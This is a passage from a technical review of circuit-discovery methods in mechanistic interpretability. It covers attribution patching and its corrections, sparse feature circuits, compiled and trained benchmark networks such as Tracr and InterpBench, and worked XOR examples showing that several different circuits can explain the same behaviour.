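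Better estimates improved the recovery of important heads. For IOI in GPT-2, attribution patching found 95% of the 20 heads with the largest true effects, and the one-step correction found all of them. Head 11 in layer 4, part of the hand-found circuit, had a true effect of 0.77 and ranked seventh. Attribution patching estimated 0.17 and ranked it 27th, while the correction estimated 0.40 and ranked it 12th. For greater-than, five steps raised the share of the top five heads found from 70% to 83%. These tests treat the ranking from exact patching as correct, so they measure how well the approximation matches patching, which can itself miss parts of a mechanism.

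The compute needed for the correction is a serious objection to it. Attribution patching is fast because one backward pass serves every component, but the correction needs separate calculations for each. Zhang and Wang count one forward and two backward passes per head for a single step. An exact patch of the same head needs only one forward pass once the corrupted activations are stored. By this count, patching a suspect head would take less compute than correcting its estimate. It is also unclear whether the correction takes less compute than integrated gradients. Zhang and Wang omitted integrated gradients for Llama because it required too much compute, but by their own count its ten steps need as many backward passes per head as five second-order steps.

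### A few exact patches

A follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), uses exact patches instead and found that the errors have a pattern. In a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Many components' errors on a single prompt had the same sign, and a component misestimated on one prompt tended to be misestimated similarly on others.

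For a single prompt, their method patches a small sample of components exactly, takes the median error and adds it to every unchecked estimate. If the sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50, each unchecked estimate rises by 0.03, and the one extreme error has no influence. The method uses the remaining computing time to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates. On MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to patch the components with the largest estimates.

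The gains were greater for average effects over many prompts. The researchers learned each attention head's typical error from some prompts and used it to correct the head's average effect on others, which reduced the error on factual prompts by 75% to 79%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accurate estimates of individual components' effects do not guarantee a faithful circuit, because a circuit test changes many components together.

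### Interactions in the addition network

The addition network shows what a first-order estimate misses. The figures here come from the idealised Clock and Pizza formulas, not from a run on a trained network. At one frequency, the Clock's score for the correct answer c is cos(w(a+b−c)), which multiplies coordinates of a by coordinates of b. Attribution patching is exact if only a changes, because b's coordinates are then constants and the score is a linear function of a's, but it fails when both numbers change.

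| Change in the angles of a and b | True change in score | Attribution patching | With the second-order term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° and 0° | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 60° and 60° | −1.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| 60° and −60° | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |

In the last row, the sum and the correct answer are unchanged, but attribution patching still predicts a large fall. It adds the separate effects of a and b and leaves out their product, the step that makes the network add angles. This affects circuit discovery because an edge from the embedding to a head carries both numbers, unless the graph separates token positions. Including the second-order term restores the product exactly.

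In the Pizza formula, attribution patching can fail even if only one number changes. If a and b start at the same angle and a moves by 60 degrees, the score falls by 0.57, but the estimated fall at the averaged point is 0.25. A trained network's attention and ReLU neurons would add errors in either case.

### From components to latents

The addition network's frequencies share the same edges, and a language model's attention head can likewise carry several variables at once. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, addressed this by applying attribution patching to SAE latents. They write an activation x as the SAE's reconstruction plus whatever it missed:

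x = Σ zᵢdᵢ + b + ε

where zᵢ is the value of latent i, dᵢ is its dictionary vector and ε is the error. Each latent becomes a node in the graph, and so does each error. The effect of changing latent i to its value on the corrupted prompt is approximately

(z′ᵢ − zᵢ) · (dᵢ · ∇ₓM)

If a latent falls from 2 to 0 and M rises by 0.3 per unit of the latent, the score is −2 × 0.3 = −0.6. One backward pass can score tens of thousands of latents, far too many for ACDC to test individually.

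The linear approximation is unusually accurate for units as small as single latents. On the IOI task, Zhang and Wang compared estimated and exact effects for about 2,500 latents in each of two layers of GPT-2 Small and found correlations above 0.999. This is probably because the second-order error shrinks with the square of the change, and patching one latent changes the activation much less than patching the whole activation. Marks and colleagues also found good agreement in Pythia-70M, except in the earliest layers, where attribution patching underestimated the effects. They used integrated gradients to correct this.

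They tested the method on four kinds of subject–verb agreement. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. The comparison favours the latents somewhat, because an error node can hold a whole vector and a neuron holds one number. The errors made up only 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, but removing the error nodes for the main activations between layers severely damaged the model's performance. The dictionary therefore misses some of what the model uses for this task, and the circuit shows where that missing information is but not what it represents.

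Other faults in an SAE, such as the over-splitting that Makelov and colleagues found, would also carry over into the circuit. If ten latents for one concept each had an effect of 0.5 on a different tenth of the prompts and none on the rest, each would average 0.05. Marks and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 for the circuit they examined most closely, so a search with that threshold would miss all ten, even though together they matter on every prompt.

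That circuit had 86 nodes and handled sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete". Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural. Others detect the start of the inserted clause and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. A final group promotes the matching verb form. This account is easy to follow, but the circuit explains only a small part of the behaviour, with a faithfulness of 0.21.

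Nobody had worked out a latent-level circuit for this task by hand, so only an indirect comparison was possible. The discovered circuit overlapped heavily with the one for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", and less with those for simpler sentences. An earlier study by Finlayson and colleagues had found the same pattern using a different method.

In a more direct test, the researchers planted an unwanted signal by training a classifier to distinguish two professions on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then inspected the latents in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy for profession rose from 62% to 88%, while its agreement with gender fell from 87% to 54%, close to chance. The latents therefore let a person find and remove most of the unwanted signal without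 any examples that separated gender from profession.

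## Circuits known by construction, and different circuits that score equally well

Tests of ACDC and attribution patching have mostly compared their results with circuits that people found by hand, and those circuits are incomplete. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a circuit and then making a network that contains it. They either calculate the weights from a program or train a network until it responds to interventions as the program does.

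### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that calculates a transformer's weights from a program written in RASP, a small language whose instructions correspond to parts of a transformer. Some instructions change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. Others choose which positions each position reads from and average the values there, as an attention head does.

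The program that Miller and colleagues used, which calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter x, takes two steps. For the tokens x, a, c, x:

1. An MLP marks each x, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. An attention head averages the marks over all positions so far, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr builds each instruction from a library of hand-made MLPs and attention heads, arranges them in layers, and gives each variable its own activation dimensions. The network for this program has 14 dimensions, of which twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the shares.

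The correct circuit is known exactly, but compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition, so a tool could recover much of the circuit by listing the non-zero weights. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by learning a matrix that compresses the activations into fewer dimensions, while keeping all other weights fixed. The x-counting network still worked with six dimensions instead of 14.

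A compressed network for sorting numbers was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled original. The compiled network stores each number's target position using one dimension per possible position, while the compressed one apparently stores it as a single quantity. This difference arose even though training rewarded the compressed network for matching the original at every layer, and it means the program no longer describes exactly how the compressed network works. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for a tool.

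### Training a network to contain a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train the weights by gradient descent. They match each head and MLP in a compiled Tracr network to one in a new transformer. During training, they patch a matched component in each network with its value from another input, then update the new transformer's weights to bring its output closer to the compiled network's.

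An earlier form of this method, interchange intervention training, patches only the matched components. Suppose that the program calculates 3x + 2 and the matched component outputs 3x. Two unmatched components could output x and −x, which cancel, so the network passes every test during training. But if the network is processing x = 2, replacing the output x with its value for x = 5 raises the answer from 8 to 11. Gupta and colleagues therefore also patch unmatched components during training and penalise any change in the answer.

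The resulting weights resemble those of a normally trained network because training constrains only how the network responds to patches. For the x-counting program, the KL divergence from a normally trained network's weight distribution was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled network. The trained networks also reacted more like normal ones when the researchers removed the components that ACDC had rejected.

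To check that the networks used the intended circuits, Gupta and colleagues patched each component with its value from another input. Patching a component outside the circuit almost never changed the answer, and the most influential one changed it on 9% of inputs. Without the stricter training, patching some outside components had large effects.

Other kinds of patch gave less consistent results. In one network, setting a single component outside the circuit to zero changed every answer. The training penalty makes outside components constant across inputs but doesn't make them zero, so the rest of the network may rely on that constant. Replacing everything outside the circuit with averages left accuracy between 63% and 100% on the 14 classification tasks. For the x-counting network, it reduced accuracy to 0% when answers had to be within 0.05 of the correct value, but accuracy was 84% with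 a tolerance of 0.25. A circuit can therefore be correct by construction and still fail a common faithfulness test.

InterpBench's networks are also unusually easy to disrupt. In the one that completes the Mary-and-John sentences, patching a component in the circuit changed the answer on 48% to 100% of inputs. In GPT-2 Small, patching a component in the hand-found circuit changed the answer on only about 3% of inputs on average, probably because other components can take over. InterpBench therefore doesn't test whether a tool can handle that redundancy.

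### What the InterpBench comparison found

InterpBench contains 86 networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on the Mary-and-John circuit. Gupta and colleagues compared five discovery methods on the 16 main networks, scoring each method by its AUROC for edges, and added most of the other networks later. The table compares ACDC with the other four methods. The last column estimates the probability that ACDC scores higher than the other method when one picks a network at random for each, so 0.5 means no difference.

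| ACDC compared with | p-value | Probability that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) | 0.099 | 0.56 |

ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing applied to components, a comparison that tests on hand-found circuits had left unresolved. It only slightly beat subnetwork probing applied to edges, and a p-value of 0.028 is weak evidence when the study makes ten such comparisons. The test found no significant difference between EAP-IG and ACDC, but with 16 networks it could easily have missed a small one, so it does not establish Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks.

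EAP had mostly beaten ACDC on the circuits found by hand, so its poor result here may come from how the researchers trained the networks. They continued until the networks passed every intervention test on the validation data, and found that the gradients had become very small. This would hurt EAP but not ACDC.

This also weakens an argument that Gupta and colleagues make for the benchmark. They acknowledge that the networks are small and contain only one algorithm each, but argue that a method that fails on them will not work on large language models. A method could fail on these networks because their gradients are tiny and still work on a network with ordinary gradients.

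The ground-truth circuit is less certain for edges than for components, because training patched whole heads and MLPs, never individual edges. It also doesn't specify whether a head uses its attention pattern, the values it moves, or both, so the benchmark merges each head's separate inputs before scoring.

### Recovery and faithfulness in a larger benchmark

Mueller and colleagues used the same training method to build the only network in their benchmark whose circuit is known. It has six layers with four heads each and runs a simplified version of the Mary-and-John circuit. For ordinary language models, they measured how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuit sizes, so 0 is ideal. The table shows both measures for the same task.

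| Method | AUROC, known circuit | Distance, GPT-2 Small | Distance, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, patching with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, patching from other inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
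| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Exact patching found the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 Small but did worse than random at recovering the known circuit, with an AUROC of 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that the effect of patching one edge at a time is a poor guide to the effect of changing many together. Neither suggestion explains why the ranking would be worse than random.

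EAP with averages shows the opposite pattern, with good recovery and poor faithfulness. The columns describe different networks, and one known circuit is not enough to determine which method recovers circuits best. Still, these results are no reason to assume that the most faithful method is also the most accurate.

Later work on the benchmark has not filled this gap. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes a competition in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods. Another dropped edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data, and came closest to the full models' behaviour on several tasks. The results table has no score on the known circuit for any of the new methods, so their gains are only in faithfulness.

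Mueller and colleagues also tested whether SAE latents could locate variables such as the carried 1 in a sum. They learned which latents to patch so that the model's answers would change as a proposed algorithm predicts. The latents worked no better than the raw coordinates of the activations. A supervised search for directions, guided by the proposed algorithm, worked best. These algorithms are hypotheses about language models, not mechanisms built into them, so a low score can also mean that the hypothesis is wrong.

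### Hidden states as a reference

Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, controlled the data instead of the network. The data came from a hidden Markov model with four states and six symbols. Such a model moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a visible symbol at each step. Small transformers learned to predict the next symbol almost as well as is mathematically possible.

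To recover the states, Abdullah X sorted the activations into four clusters, matched each cluster to a hidden state, and counted how often the network moved from one cluster to another. The table compares the recovered and true transition probabilities by KL divergence, where lower is better. The three settings differ in how clearly the symbols reveal the state.

| Setting | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled labels | Effect of swaps |
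|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.227 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.072 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.002 |

In the easy setting, an untrained network gave almost the same result, so the clusters mostly reflect the input symbols rather than anything the network learned. Training clearly helped only in the medium setting.

The last column measures whether the clusters matter for the output, by how much more the prediction changes when an activation comes from a different cluster than when it comes from the same one. The effect was large in the easy setting and nearly zero in the hard one. An SAE did not improve the recovered transitions, but it had only two passes through the data, so this is weak evidence about SAEs in general.

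This reference is weaker than a built-in circuit because the researcher knows the process that produced the data, but not the algorithm that the transformer uses. An ideal predictor would track the probability of each of the four states, so four clusters can describe such a network only roughly.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

All these scores are based on the assumption that only one circuit is correct. The strict training used for InterpBench enforces this to some extent by preventing components outside the circuit from affecting the answer, but ordinary training has no such constraint.

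Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network computed XOR with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. When they ran each of its subgraphs on its own, 85 computed XOR perfectly.

They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a subgraph with a logic gate. A neuron with activations 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs could stand for OR if anything above 0 counts as true, or for AND if only 2 does. They kept every set of labels that remained consistent through to the output, an average of 536 per subgraph and more than 45,000 in total.

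Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so starting from the algorithm didn't single out one explanation.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search left out the larger circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

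These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but if a network holds two copies of a variable, both placements are correct. Many of the explanations also use different algorithms, however, and choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

### Two circuits for XOR

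A network with four hidden neurons is enough to show the problem. The inputs a and b are 0 or 1, and the neurons are

p = ReLU(a + b)

q = ReLU(a + b − 1)

r = ReLU(a − b)

s = ReLU(b − a)

The network computes y = p − 2q + r + s and outputs "true" if y is above 0.5. The neurons p and q count the true inputs, and their terms cancel if there are two. The neurons r and s check whether one input is larger than the other.

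| a, b | p and q only | r and s only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

On the four possible inputs, both pairs and the whole network give the same answers, so any score based on these answers would rate the two circuits equally. The circuits are the same size, but they share no neurons and use different algorithms. They give different answers in the last row, but that row uses 2, which is not a valid input, so a researcher might never test it.

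Patching can still show that neither circuit is complete. On the input 0, 1, replacing q with its value from 1, 1 lowers the output from 2 to 0 and changes the answer, although q is not in the circuit of r and s. On the input 0, 0, replacing s with its value from 0, 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 and also changes the answer, although s is not in the circuit of p and q. Only an account that includes all four neurons predicts both results.

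### Different edges, same computation

The same ambiguity affects circuit discovery in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether circuits depend on how common the words in the prompts are. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers ran ACDC on five Pythia models with tokens from four frequency bands and a mixed control. Three runs for each combination of model and token set gave 75 circuits.

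The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that the models process rare and common tokens differently. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits also improved performance on the other bands. A core of edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Swapping internal activations between bands also worked. Repeated runs on the same band produced different circuits too, so part of the variation comes from ACDC itself.

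As a control for this negative result, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules. In those six, the same analysis found differences in both the edges and the computation, so it can detect separate mechanisms. It could still have missed advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points in the Pythia models, or differences within a single component.

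How a circuit was tested also affected the conclusion. Some evaluations keep every outgoing edge of any component that has an edge in the circuit. If ACDC selects two of a head's 100 outgoing edges, such a test keeps all 100. Keeping the extra edges raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends keeping only the selected edges and repeating the search to see which edges appear in most runs.

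### Circuits that pruning creates

The different circuits in the Pythia models seemed to reflect the same real computation, but pruning can also produce a circuit that the intact network does not use. If the XOR network also had copies of r and s with output weights of −1, the copies would cancel r and s, and the network would depend on p and q alone. A pruning method could still delete the copies along with p and q, leaving a circuit of r and s that would answer every valid input correctly.

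Something similar can happen in language models. Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are zero, and pruned them to obtain small, readable circuits. A later replication reproduced much of this work and tested whether the intact models work the way the circuits do. In one test, the pruned circuit had to predict "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, a rule with no basis in the language the model had learned. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, so high accuracy did not show that the intact model used the rule. Circuit size was some indication that it did not, since the real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed only about 10 nodes.

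Individual parts also played different roles in the pruned circuit than in the intact model. One attention head attended strongly back to the name in the intact model but equally to every token in the circuit. The circuit worked because the remaining value nodes responded almost only to names. Another node responded to male names in the intact model and to female names in the circuit.

The clearest evidence came from prompts with two names, where the pronoun should match the first. The prompts used for pruning always paired a man's name with a woman's, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The intact model can't have relied on that shortcut, because it was right on 81% of prompts in which both names had the same gender. The 77 successful pruning runs all gave circuits that did well on the pruning prompts, but many of these circuits were almost always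 wrong when both names had the same gender.

This replication set removed nodes to zero, which may have made the problem worse. The results concern one pruning method and small models. ACDC removes edges only while the output stays close to the full network's, so it should be much less likely to find an invented rule like the one with "when" and "is". It could still find a shortcut that fits every prompt in the data.

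### Several correct descriptions

Having more than one explanation can be fine. Physicists can describe the same motion with forces or with energies and get the same predictions. Similarly, the coset and matrix accounts of permutation networks both describe real properties of the neurons. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

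This reply works well when the explanations differ in their level of detail. "The network counts the true inputs" and "p minus twice q" describe the same part of the XOR network, and both can be correct. The reply doesn't work when one person claims that p and q alone produce the output and another claims that r and s do. Those claims predict different results for the same patch, so an experiment can distinguish between them.

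In the version of the XOR network with cancelling copies, patching s alone would upset the cancellation and change the answer, which makes s look important, but patching r, s and both copies together changes nothing. A good test therefore patches groups of components as well as single ones, includes components outside the proposed circuit, and uses inputs that were not used to find it. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) provides six separate checks because changing only the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

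Gupta and colleagues made the same change when training 69 later networks, patching a random half of the components outside the circuit at once instead of one at a time. With single patches, another outside component could have learned to compensate for the patched one, and the network would then have passed the test while still computing part of its answer outside the intended circuit.
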